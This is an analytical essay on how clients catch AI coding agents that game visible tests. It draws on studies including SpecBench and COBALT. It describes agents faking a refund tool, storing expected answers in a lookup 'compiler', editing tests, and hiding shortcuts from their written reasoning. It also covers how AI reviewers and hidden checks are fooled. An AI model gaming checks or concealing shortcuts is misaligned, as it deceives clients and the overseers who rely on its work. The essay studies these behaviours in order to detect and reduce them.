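| Agent responds to | Can detect | Can miss | Faked refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible tests** | Any failure the tests cover, within seconds | Everything else, including code that exists only to pass | Passes, because the list of waiting refunds is empty |
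| **AI reviewers** | Suspicious code, and conflicts between the code and the written request | Misreadings the reviewer shares, and needs nobody wrote down | Reviewer may see that the tool never sends a payment |
| **Client who uses the result** | Wrong results in daily work, including needs nobody wrote down | Cases the client never tries, and harm that appears late | Customers complain that no money has arrived |

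Most projects combine the three, but a client in a hurry may leave the agent iterating for hours with only its tests for feedback. Researchers have also studied that loop the most.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for a common data format to the core of an operating system, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

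For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine the same features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets. The measure is:

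**Gap = percentage of visible tests passed − percentage of held-out tests passed**

The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source program OpenCode in about 2,000 runs. In each run, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent for a better version and chose which one to continue from. Visible scores ended near the maximum for every model, but held-out scores differed widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three methods of choosing versions.

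Large programs had the worst gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so size alone predicts little about a particular run. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but no held-out test.

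A client might respond by showing the agent tests that combine features. When the researchers tried this, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. But it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. The database result is less impressive than it looks because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

### Gaming or unfinished work

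Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking. Some of their cases fit the name well. In one attempt at the compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table, printed the stored answer, and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. The agent far more often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers say this was not deliberate.

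Ordinary mistakes can produce a gap too, because a test that combines features has more ways to fail. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly in 95% of cases, and its faults are independent. It passes 95% of tests that use one feature, but its pass rate on tests that use five is:

**0.95⁵ ≈ 77%**

That is an 18-point gap without any gaming. The measure can also miss failure, since a program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero.

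A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision is the clearest example of how hard it is to tell reward hacking from unfinished work. Its developers had never used SpecBench's tests, so the compiler could not have gamed them, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The large test suite used to develop it had contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking against that suite, but it is at least as accurate to call the compiler unfinished.

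If we judge gaming by what the criterion favours, the lookup table qualifies, because the visible tests rewarded it more than an honest attempt at a compiler. The disconnected database features are a borderline case, because the tests gave no extra credit for the poor design but also gave the agent no reason to spend effort on a better one. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that we can learn little about a large program from its passing visible tests, but it is much weaker evidence of how often agents game specifications.

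If the agent has not finished group refunds, the client needs to tell it what is missing, but if it has faked them, it may respond to a new test by faking again.

### What further rounds add

In SpecBench, more rounds did not reliably close the gap, which suggests that early versions were not merely rough. The typical gap never disappeared, it rose late in the runs of Codex and Claude Code, and the largest gaps often grew.

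The gap can grow even when the software improves. If a program goes from passing 50% of visible tests and 45% of held-out ones to passing 98% and 75%, its gap rises from 5 points to 23, even though the later version passes more of both. But in the run that produced the lookup table, an earlier version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program dropped it because the table scored higher.

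*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same four researchers, followed agents through 100 rounds of improving programs. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents tried to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics processor. They could see how fast the kernel ran alone, and the researchers then measured whether using it sped up the training of a complete AI model. In ten scheduling, packing and similar problems from ALE-Bench, the agents saw their scores on some test cases, and the researchers held back the rest.

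In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the held-back score did not. On the kernels, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and 57.8 points after 100. The researchers conclude that most of the real gains came early.

These figures probably overstate gaming as well. If a calculation takes 2% of training time, a legitimate kernel that doubles its speed saves only 1% of the total, which measurement noise could hide. On ALE-Bench, a program counts as "gaming" if it works better on the visible cases than on the others, which can happen without any trick.

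Extra rounds can produce more gamed work even if the agent never becomes more inclined to cheat. For example, suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 2% chance of being right, a 10% chance of passing the visible tests by gaming them, and an 88% chance of failing. The agent stops at the first pass.

| Outcome | After 1 attempt | After up to 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Right version** | 2% | 15% |
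| **Gamed version** | 10% | 77% |
| **No version passes** | 88% | 8% |

More attempts make it likelier that the client gets something, but gamed versions still make up five-sixths of whatever passes:

**Gamed share = 10% ÷ (10% + 2%) ≈ 83%**

If the task is easier and 20% of attempts are right, the gamed share falls to a third. Under the formula, the number of rounds does not affect the share. The client can reduce it only by making honest success easier or using a check that lets fewer gamed versions through. Real attempts are not independent, because agents build on earlier versions and learn from failures, which can raise or lower the share.

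### AI reviewers

Suppose an AI reviewer reads every version that passes the tests and rejects 80% of the gamed ones. On the hard task, the gamed share of accepted versions falls from 83% to 50%. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects half of the correct versions, the share is 67%, so the reviewer has to recognise correct work as well as gamed work.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that some agents paused to look through their past versions for signs of gaming, but not consistently.

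| When the agent reviewed itself | Gaming on KernelBench | Gaming on ALE-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Never** | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| **After 10% of steps, at random** | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| **After 15% of steps, at random** | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| **After 20% of steps, at random** | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| **After each new best visible score** | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of these differences may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help with kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing after each new best score coincided with the least gaming on one benchmark and the most on the other. Even with the reviews, the agent was still trying to raise the visible score.

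Separate reviewers have been better at stopping gaming. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which one agent had learned to game its tests and wrote plans for the others. Asking the coding agents to review their own work reduced gaming in every case, though most still gamed some tasks. Separate AI reviewers blocked most of the gamed programs, and several let through almost none. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers accepted more gamed programs when the researchers told them the tests had passed. A client who wants a second opinion on the refund tool should therefore ask for it before showing the reviewer the test results.

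*EvilGenie* (2025) reports even more encouraging results. Its programming problems made it easy for agents to store the expected answers or edit the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases of gaming, and held-out tests improved detection very little. This does not necessarily conflict with the SpecBench results, because a table of stored answers is easy to spot in the code, whereas nobody may notice that two database features fail together until someone runs them together.

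Reviewers can also drift away from human judgment along with the agent they review. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model revise college application essays while another copy scored them and suggested improvements. After five rounds with GPT-3.5, the AI judge's scores had risen well above those of human graders who used the same criteria, and the human scores had fallen in the last round. The graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. This is an early example of in-context reward hacking, in which a model starts to exploit a flawed judge during a conversation, without further training.

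When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The difference between the judge's scores and the human scores also stopped being statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and current models are much stronger, so the remedy now matters more than the size of the effect in 2024. A client can give each version to a new reviewer that sees the request and the current work, but none of the discussion that led to it.

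### A client who uses the result

None of these experiments includes a client who gives feedback between iterations. Pan and colleagues' graders read the essays afterwards, and the writer never received their assessments. FeatureLoop's failure reports came from hidden tests, not from a person.

Even so, using the software probably exposes some gaming that tests cannot. The faked refund passes because the test checks a list inside the tool, which the agent can change. The agent can't change the customer's bank account, so the customer can see that the money never arrived. Weber found the worst fault in her grading system in the same way.

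However, using the agent's work exposes gaming only where the faked result matters to someone who will speak up. A customer who never receives a refund will complain within days, but one who is refunded twice may not. If the client only looks at a demonstration, that demonstration is another visible test, and the agent has to satisfy only what the client can see on the screen.

The client's complaints can become visible tests too. Suppose the events manager writes, "Ms Okafor's refund hasn't arrived." The agent could add a line of code that refunds only her, and the manager would see the complaint resolved. After ten such rounds, the tool would refund those ten customers and still fake everyone else's refunds.

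### Selecting agents on a separate score

Weco AI, the company that built SpecBench, also reported the best evidence that iteration can reduce gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves a program using a score it can see. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, including how it chooses between versions and what it remembers. The system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent then does better on held-out scores.

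Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. About a quarter of the rewrites it scored and rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so a system that relied on that score could have kept them.

The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on kernels, a kind of task not used in the selection. They checked 38 combinations of a kernel and a model that used it. They counted a combination as gaming if the kernel ran more than 2% faster alone but either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

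| Agent | Combinations gamed |
|---|---:|
| **Starting version** | 55% |
| **Rewrite 47** | 39% |
| **Rewrite 85** | 32% |
| **Company's own agent, built by people** | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine of the 38 combinations in a single series of rewrites, so its exact size is uncertain. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer speedups, although both rewritten versions did better than the original on four other benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites reduced the gaming. One candidate is the final version's standing instruction that hidden data will decide the model's score and that the model should prefer robust solutions.

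The final version also included a patch for a held-out scoring program that crashed whenever one of its test cases failed. The researchers note that the patch repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring about this agent, but the patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how the supposedly separate check ran.

This experiment shows that repeated selection on a separate score can produce agents that game less, but it doesn't show that an agent corrects a gamed refund tool when the client sends it back. The ticket seller can benefit from choosing an agent whose developers selected it this way, but cannot repeat an eight-day search for every tool.

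Attempts to correct a model during training can also backfire. Hu and colleagues cite findings by Baker and colleagues (2025) and Hadida and colleagues (2026) that penalising a model for disclosing its shortcuts, in its reasoning or its final answers, can lead it to hide them. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, the written reasoning of two models hid or disguised nearly all of their gaming, although the training was not designed to make them conceal it.

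Training puts a model through a vast number of attempts and adjusts it towards whatever avoided the penalty, which can mean either not taking the shortcut or not mentioning it. A client's complaint during a task changes only the text the agent is working from, not the model, and the next session starts without the complaint unless someone saves it. The findings therefore do not show that an agent will hide its shortcuts if a client complains about them. They still matter to the client, because if training has taught a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, reading that reasoning will not reveal them.

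### An independent check

Iteration can correct gaming only if something outside the agent's control reveals it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could rewrite both its program and its tests. Across 35 combinations of model and game, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's tests, yet 15 played worse than a program that pressed buttons at random.

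The researchers then added a hidden check, which ran each new program, compared its score with the current program's, and kept the current program if the new one was clearly worse. On the game Breakout, this improved the final result for all six models they compared. The agent learned only whether the check had accepted its program. When the researchers also showed the agent the check's scores, five of the six models did worse and the sixth did equally well.

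This seems to conflict with FeatureLoop, where agents did better when they received descriptions of what had failed. The client can apply both findings by keeping two separate sets of examples. The events manager can describe any failure in the first set so the agent can repair it. For the second set, which might compare 20 bookings with the bank's records, she tells the agent only "accepted" or "rejected".

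Even a hidden check becomes less reliable with reuse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that passing a check that has already judged many earlier proposals does not prove that the software has improved. If a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent faulty versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The client should therefore replace some of the secret examples from time to time. The check can also accept a worse version and reject better ones. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, it accepted a program whose real score had dropped from 17.6 to 13.8, then rejected all 19 later candidates.

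Thorough checks use a lot of resources, so it makes sense to save them for decisions they could change. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) tested this in a driving simulator with eight candidate programs. Spreading the thorough tests evenly led to an average loss of 0.0435 from picking the wrong candidate, while aiming them at the choices they were most likely to change reduced that loss to 0.0055. Similarly, the ticket seller gains more from using bank records to check the version about to go into service than from using them to check three trial layouts.

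### Feedback about the need

An independent check can find a fault and still produce a message that misleads the agent. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 184 programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two tests in each. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test, which could be a correct test or one of the two false ones.

All six models became less accurate over repeated attempts and abandoned correct programs. They often treated their first reading of the problem as mistaken and began to solve a different one, and most of them seldom hard-coded the wrong answer. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit the latest message and change it back after the next, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often accumulated errors.

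Both models are from 2025. Training can reduce the problem. When Chen and colleagues included false test results in one small model's training, the number of bad changes they identified fell from 855 to 85. But the model did slightly worse on a separate set of new problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

A client's complaint is usually true, but it can be as narrow as a single failed test. "The list still isn't empty" describes a symptom, which an agent can remove by emptying the list. A message that describes the need, such as "Every customer who cancelled must receive the money once, and the bank's records must show it", rules out the faked refund, the special payment to Ms Okafor and the double refund. No experiment described here directly compares these two kinds of message, so the advice to describe the need rests on how agents misuse narrow feedback.

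### Complete repair

After someone finds the gaming and describes what they need, the agent still has to fix everything. Agents often fail at this even when the faults don't involve gaming. In FeatureLoop, they fully repaired only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections.

An agent that fakes refunds by labelling bookings "refunded" without paying the customers leaves false records as well as bad code. Hundreds of bookings may carry the label, the monthly report will have counted them, and the agent may have used the same trick for group bookings. The agent has to correct both the code and the records, and someone has to pay the customers. The client should also replace the old test, which any future agent could pass in the same way, with one that compares the bookings with the payments.

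Discarding a gamed version may be easier than repairing it. In a smaller comparison on Breakout, Guo and colleagues gave agents the same number of attempts under three arrangements. The average final score was 7.7 when each new program replaced the last. It was 13.9 when the choice to keep the earlier program was based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 when it was based on the hidden check. The best scores reached during the attempts were similar under all three arrangements, so most of the benefit came from being able to keep a good version.

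Quick rebuilding helps the client most here. If the agent can build a refund tool in minutes, the client can replace a bad one instead of repairing it. But the client needs a saved earlier version, or at least a better request, and has to know which version to trust. In the SpecBench run that ended with a table of stored answers, the earlier attempts still included the real compiler, but its visible score was lower than the table's.

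## Who is available to answer and to judge

The fourth premise of the cheap-rework argument is that someone who knows the need is available at every cycle. At the ticket shop, that person is the events manager, who has to notice that payments are missing before a gamed refund tool can be replaced, and has to answer when an agent asks about festival refunds. The premise held for Weber in St. Gallen because she was her own client. On most projects, the person who knows the need has other work and may not be available at every cycle.

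A client who writes a full specification can put most of what they know on paper and then turn to something else. If the specification is loose, more of that knowledge stays in the client's head, and the builder needs it in every cycle. When the client is away, the builder has to wait, ask someone else or guess. Guessing is more tempting when building is fast. A team that takes two weeks over an increment can work on another part while it waits a day for an answer, but an agent that builds a version in 12 minutes could produce dozens in that time.

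### The on-site customer

Extreme Programming's solution is an on-site customer who works alongside the programmers. An early example was C3, the Chrysler payroll project that Cockburn cites as a small team's success, but a count of developers leaves out the customer's work.

*The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, a thesis, describes how much work the customer does. Besides the official job of supplying the requirements and running the acceptance tests, the customer unofficially deals with funders and end users, and has to keep the trust of both the programmers and the wider business. Teams agreed that having a customer on site was a drastic improvement on working from documents. But the customers were constantly under pressure and worked long hours, and the thesis concludes that the arrangement appears unsustainable. Martin, Biddle and Noble reached a similar conclusion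 from a series of case studies in *The XP Customer Role in Practice*.

*The XP customer team* (Martin, Biddle and Noble, 2009) found that a team always did the customer's job in Extreme Programming, although many readers of the early books took the customer to be one person. The thesis lists ten roles on such teams, including an acceptance tester, a "Political Advisor" and a "Super-Secretary". *XP customer practices* (Martin, Biddle and Noble, 2009) describes practices that successful teams used to support their customers, such as training them in a "boot camp", giving them an apprentice and having them work in pairs. The studies show that the role strained people even when programmers wrote all the code by hand, but because they are qualitative, they can't establish what share of customers burn out.

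Boehm and Turner list five qualities of a good customer representative, abbreviated as CRACK: collaborative, representative, authorised, committed and knowledgeable. The events manager is knowledgeable about refunds. But the finance director may be the only person authorised to set the approval limit, and the part-time staff who will use the tool daily may work differently from the events manager. If she approves a version alone, the finance director may overrule her a week later.

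### Clients who stay away

Many agile teams have had less help than this. In *The impact of inadequate customer collaboration on self-organizing Agile teams*, Hoda, Noble and Marshall (2011) studied 30 practitioners from 16 organisations in New Zealand and India over three years. Lack of customer involvement was among the biggest challenges the teams faced. They coped with strategies that the researchers call "Agile Undercover", which let them keep working in an agile way despite it.

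A team may not realise at first that its client is absent. InfoQ's *Getting the Customer Involved* (2010) lists three warning signs from Mike Griffiths: customers say nothing during or after a demonstration, they report errors just before a release instead of at the demonstration, and the real customers appear only when the release is near. An agent is especially likely to misread the first sign, because a silent client may be happy with a version or may not have looked at it.

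A common remedy is a proxy product owner, someone who answers questions and judges the work in place of the real client or user. O'Reilly's *An All-Too-Common Problem* recommends choosing proxies by the same five criteria and adds that they must be willing to stand up to the developers and even management. Shore and Warden (2021), in *Real Customer Involvement*, describe a good proxy, a chemist on a team that built software for analysing mass spectrometer data. She had used the company's old product in a previous job, so she knew what did and didn't work.

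The right arrangement depends on who will use the software. *Real Customer Involvement*, from an earlier edition (Shore and Warden, 2008), advises companies that build software for themselves to bring in their real customers. For products sold to many customers, it warns against giving one of them too much control and recommends a product manager, supported by a customer review board, trial releases and user tests. The payments company with 2,000 merchants is in this second position, since no single merchant can speak for the others.

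Suppose the ticket shop's IT manager stands in for the events manager. He loses three things that she has:

- **Authority.** He can say what he thinks the festival policy should be, but the events manager can reverse it. Until she confirms it, the agent is building on another guess.
- **Knowledge of use.** He has read the refund policy but has never dealt with a customer who paid partly with gift vouchers.
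- **Surprise.** He helped to write the request, so he knows what each button is supposed to do. A part-time employee who misreads a button reveals a problem that he can no longer see.

The chemist knew a lot about how the product would be used. But even a proxy like her can have trouble noticing what would surprise a new user, because by the twentieth version she knows the product as well as its developers do.

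### One reviewer and sixty increments

Agents make the shortage worse by delivering more work to judge. Suppose the events manager can spend six hours a day on judging, and each increment takes her 30 minutes:

**6 hours ÷ 0.5 hours = 12 increments a day**

If the agents deliver 60 a day, she leaves 48 unjudged. She could instead look at all 60 for six minutes each. If she insists on judging every one properly, she has a backlog of 240 after a five-day week, which would take her another 20 days to clear. Judging 60 a day properly would take five people, all of whom would have to know the refund policies.

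Even 12 a day is optimistic, because she has to review rejected work again after it is revised. If she rejects half of what she reviews, including revisions, each accepted increment takes two reviews on average, so she accepts only six a day.

### How often people correct agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how much attention agents need. It collects records of real coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. The data, first released in April 2026, covered almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts by September.

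In Claude Code sessions, which supplied most of the data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. Including the times they interrupted the agent while it was working raises the figure to 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Sessions averaged about 13 prompts, so a typical developer might step in six times per session.

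Developers are also leaving more of the code to agents. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users still supervised the agents in these sessions, pushing back about as often as in others and putting more effort into prompting for each line they kept.

Users may still have checked the results less thoroughly. They kept 65% of the code agents produced in these sessions, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that better work by the agents or less careful review by the users could explain the difference. An automated scan suggests that closer checking would have been worthwhile. It found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, against 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 when people wrote all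 the code. The projects may differ in other ways, so weaker review may not explain the gap.

*SWE-chat* does not measure how long people spent judging or how much they accepted unread. Its users are early adopters who can read code. An events manager who can't read code would have to find the same faults by trying the tool.

Better agents need fewer corrections. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 recorded sessions, many of them from *SWE-chat*, into repeatable tasks. After each turn by the agent, a simulated user either sends a message based on what the original user wanted or stays silent. The measure of effort is:

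**User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints that something may be wrong**

| Model | Tasks solved per attempt | User Correction per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Across all seven models tested, the more tasks a model solved, the less correction it needed (a correlation of −0.92). But a better agent may still take up more of the client's time if the client delegates more as a result. At these rates, 60 tasks need about 130 points of correction with MiniMax and 83 with Opus, but 120 tasks with Opus need 166. The measure also counts only messages, so it omits the time it takes to discover that a message is necessary.

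### AI systems as stand-in clients

If agents can write the software, another AI system might answer their questions and judge their work. It would be available at any hour and could look at all 60 increments.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a simulated user predicts a real person's objections. The test used 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with agents. The researchers had corrected the agent at 357 of them. The simulated user predicted 95.3% of the real corrections, and 86.4% of its objections matched a real one (F1 score 0.906). It identified the exact preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time.

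On the refund tool, such a stand-in might correctly object that the approval limit is wrong, then ask for $1,000 when the client wants $500. The agent would build the wrong limit, and the record would show that a "client" had requested it. That error could be harder to notice than a guess nobody had approved.

The score for when to object also depends on how often objections are due. In the test, nearly half the moments called for a correction, which is close to the rate in *SWE-chat*, and the simulated user objected at 6% of the moments when the real person had not. If only 5 of 100 finished increments were faulty, the simulated user would, at the same rates, flag about 4.8 of the faulty ones and 5.7 of the good ones. More than half its objections would be false alarms, but the events manager would have only about ten increments to check instead of 100. A simulated user is therefore promising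 as a filter, provided it recognises faults in finished software as well as it recognised objections in conversation.

Comparisons with people in customer service are less encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 AI models play customers in the same 165 tasks, all served by the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to be more polite, give more information at once and complain less. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on seeming human and being worth using again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

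More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its behavior improved, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were also playing a role, so a real customer with money at stake might differ even more from the simulations.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. A ticket seller who tested the refund tool only on simulated customers could miss problems that affect particular groups of real ones.

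A simulated user based on one person's past work can sound fairly convincing. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 16 people's coding sessions and showed those people the simulated replies. Participants marked 49% of the replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". In *SWE-Together*, four annotators could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones.

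Simulating how a client talks is easier than simulating when the client would object. When Kim and colleagues tested the *SWE-Together* design, the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user would have stepped in, in 96.1% of replays. Real people might therefore have to correct agents more often than the scores above suggest. The newer simulator made this error in 5.6% of replays, but in about half of the replays it asked for work that the real user had never wanted.

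A simulated user also misses anything that the recorded session gives it no reason to react to. If the events manager had never mentioned vouchers, a simulation of her would not object to a tool that refunded them to a bank card. Such a simulation can repeat known preferences at any hour, but it cannot provide the unexpected reactions that make a working version worth trying.

### Spending six hours well

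A client who can't judge everything can answer questions early, make decisions in batches, or choose which increments to inspect.

Early questions save the most time when the client already knows the answer. In Li and colleagues' study, agents completed far more freelance jobs when they asked questions before building, but agents seldom ask in ordinary use, so the client should tell them to. The client's choice of agent should also depend on how detailed the opening request will be. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 tasks with five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third on tasks with detailed opening requests, and the two swapped places on tasks with brief ones. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact order is uncertain.

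Batching questions reduces interruptions. Suppose agents ask the events manager 12 questions a day, and each takes five minutes to answer and another five to get back to what she was doing. They take two hours if she answers them one by one but 65 minutes in a single sitting, which leaves time for almost two more reviews. But agents have to wait or work from a guess in the meantime. Batching suits questions such as the order of columns in a report, where the agent can record its assumption and change it later. A question about which refunds need approval should not wait if other work depends on the answer.

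The client can also avoid answering the same question twice by saving corrections for later tasks, but agents don't always follow them. *TellOnce* reports a small test based on one user's history. Agents followed 31.6% of the relevant preferences without any record of them, 55.0% when they received all of them as written rules, and 70.1% when software selected the relevant rules and checked the work against them. Even with that software, the client would have to watch for preferences the agents missed.

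To illustrate how to choose what to inspect, suppose that six of the day's 60 increments are faulty, that a 30-minute review catches 80% of faults, and that a six-minute look catches 30%. Suppose also that the events manager can pick out the 12 riskiest increments, such as those that change payments, and that these include four of the six faulty ones.

| How she spends six hours | Faults caught | Faults let through |
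|---|---:|---:|
| Judges 12 of 60, chosen at random | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Skims all 60 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Judges the 12 riskiest of 60 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Limits the agents to 12 and judges them all | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Skimming beats random selection here because even a quick look catches obvious faults. Skimming would do much worse against a faked refund, which looks correct on the screen. Choosing by risk catches the most faults, but still lets through more than ten times as many as slowing the agents down does. Slowing them down means the client gets 48 fewer increments a day, which may matter little if nobody urgently needs them.

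By the same figures, a 30-minute review of a risky increment catches about 0.27 faults on average (3.2 ÷ 12). Half an hour of early questions is therefore a better use of time if it prevents more than about one fault in every four sessions.

Risk-based selection depends on the client's idea of what is risky, which can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers who test agents on simulated customers also have people complete a smaller set of tasks, covering each subject area and both easy and hard cases. The events manager can similarly use three of her 12 daily reviews to check increments chosen at random from the supposedly safe ones. Over 20 working days she would review 60 of them. If 5% were faulty and her reviews caught every fault, the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%, although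 a rate just under that would still let through about two faulty increments a day.

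## Faults that build up over many increments

If the events manager lets through two faulty increments a day, the refund tool will contain about 40 after 20 working days. In experiments from 2026, such faults often accumulated, mainly because agents kept building on faults that nobody had reported to them. These results are evidence against the fifth premise of the cheap-rework argument, which is that faults do not accumulate.

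### A simple accumulation model

An illustrative formula shows how the number of increments matters:

**Expected undetected faults = increments × fault rate × share of faults missed**

Suppose that 10% of increments contain a fault and that checking an increment catches 80% of faults.

| Increments delivered | Increments checked | Faults left |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
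| 1,000 | 100 | 92 |

In the last row, the 100 checked increments leave two faults and the other 900 leave 90. A team that delivers every two weeks needs about a year to deliver 25 increments, while agents that deliver 60 a day deliver more than 1,000 in 17 working days. The faults are no denser in the second row than in the first, because the client gets 40 times as much software. But a single fault can cause the software to pay customers twice. The third row is closer to the events manager's position, because she can properly judge at most 12 of the 60 increments delivered each day.

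An AI reviewer could review every increment, but it may catch far fewer than 80% of the faults. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models reviewed correct and faulty versions of the same work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of them, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. At those rates, Opus would leave 77 faults among the 1,000 increments. Astra would leave 40 and send back more than 500 good increments. The faults tested were ones that agents had already missed in their own work, so they were probably harder to spot than average.

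The formula treats each fault as separate from the rest of the software. It leaves out both regressions, which affected about a tenth of the rechecked requirements in FeatureLoop, and the effect of one fault on later work.

### Building on a fault

Suppose the third increment marks a booking "refunded" when the tool sends the payment request, instead of when the bank confirms the payment. An agent could correct this in a minute at that point. By the 23rd increment, the monthly report counts bookings with that label, the code for group bookings repeats the rule, and a new screen hides "refunded" bookings from the staff. The agent now has to change all of these too. Boehm attributed his rising cost curve to such dependent work. Agents make each correction quicker, but they also add dependent work faster.

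*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. The agents kept the same files and conversation throughout a task. Later rounds added or changed requirements, and hidden tests checked all the requirements that still applied. Each agent had four attempts at a task, and a round counted as passed if any attempt passed it. The pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth.

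Some of this decline comes from the scoring, because an attempt ended at its first failure and all its later rounds counted as failed. If 82% of the successful work survived each further round, the rate in round five would be:

**46.7% × 0.82⁴ ≈ 21%**

That matches the result even if later rounds go no worse than earlier ones. The tenth round also includes only the longer tasks. Shen and colleagues found stronger evidence by letting agents start each round from a correct version of the earlier work. Agents then passed 52% to 57% of rounds three to eight, so the requests were not becoming much harder. This comparison still favours the clean start, because agents that failed early never got to try the later rounds.

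The best models in that study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are no longer current. *BOBA* tested newer ones and let them continue after a failure. Its 280 chains each contain 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting with the code left by the previous request, without being told whether its work had passed the hidden tests. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with a program that passed every test.

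Much of the loss follows from the number of requests. If each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice, 39% of chains had no failed request and no regression, and others recovered by the end. But an agent was also more likely to fail when earlier faults remained:

| Earlier requests still failing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 |
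|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **0** | 96.5% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| **1** | 93.6% | 89.4% | 84.2% |
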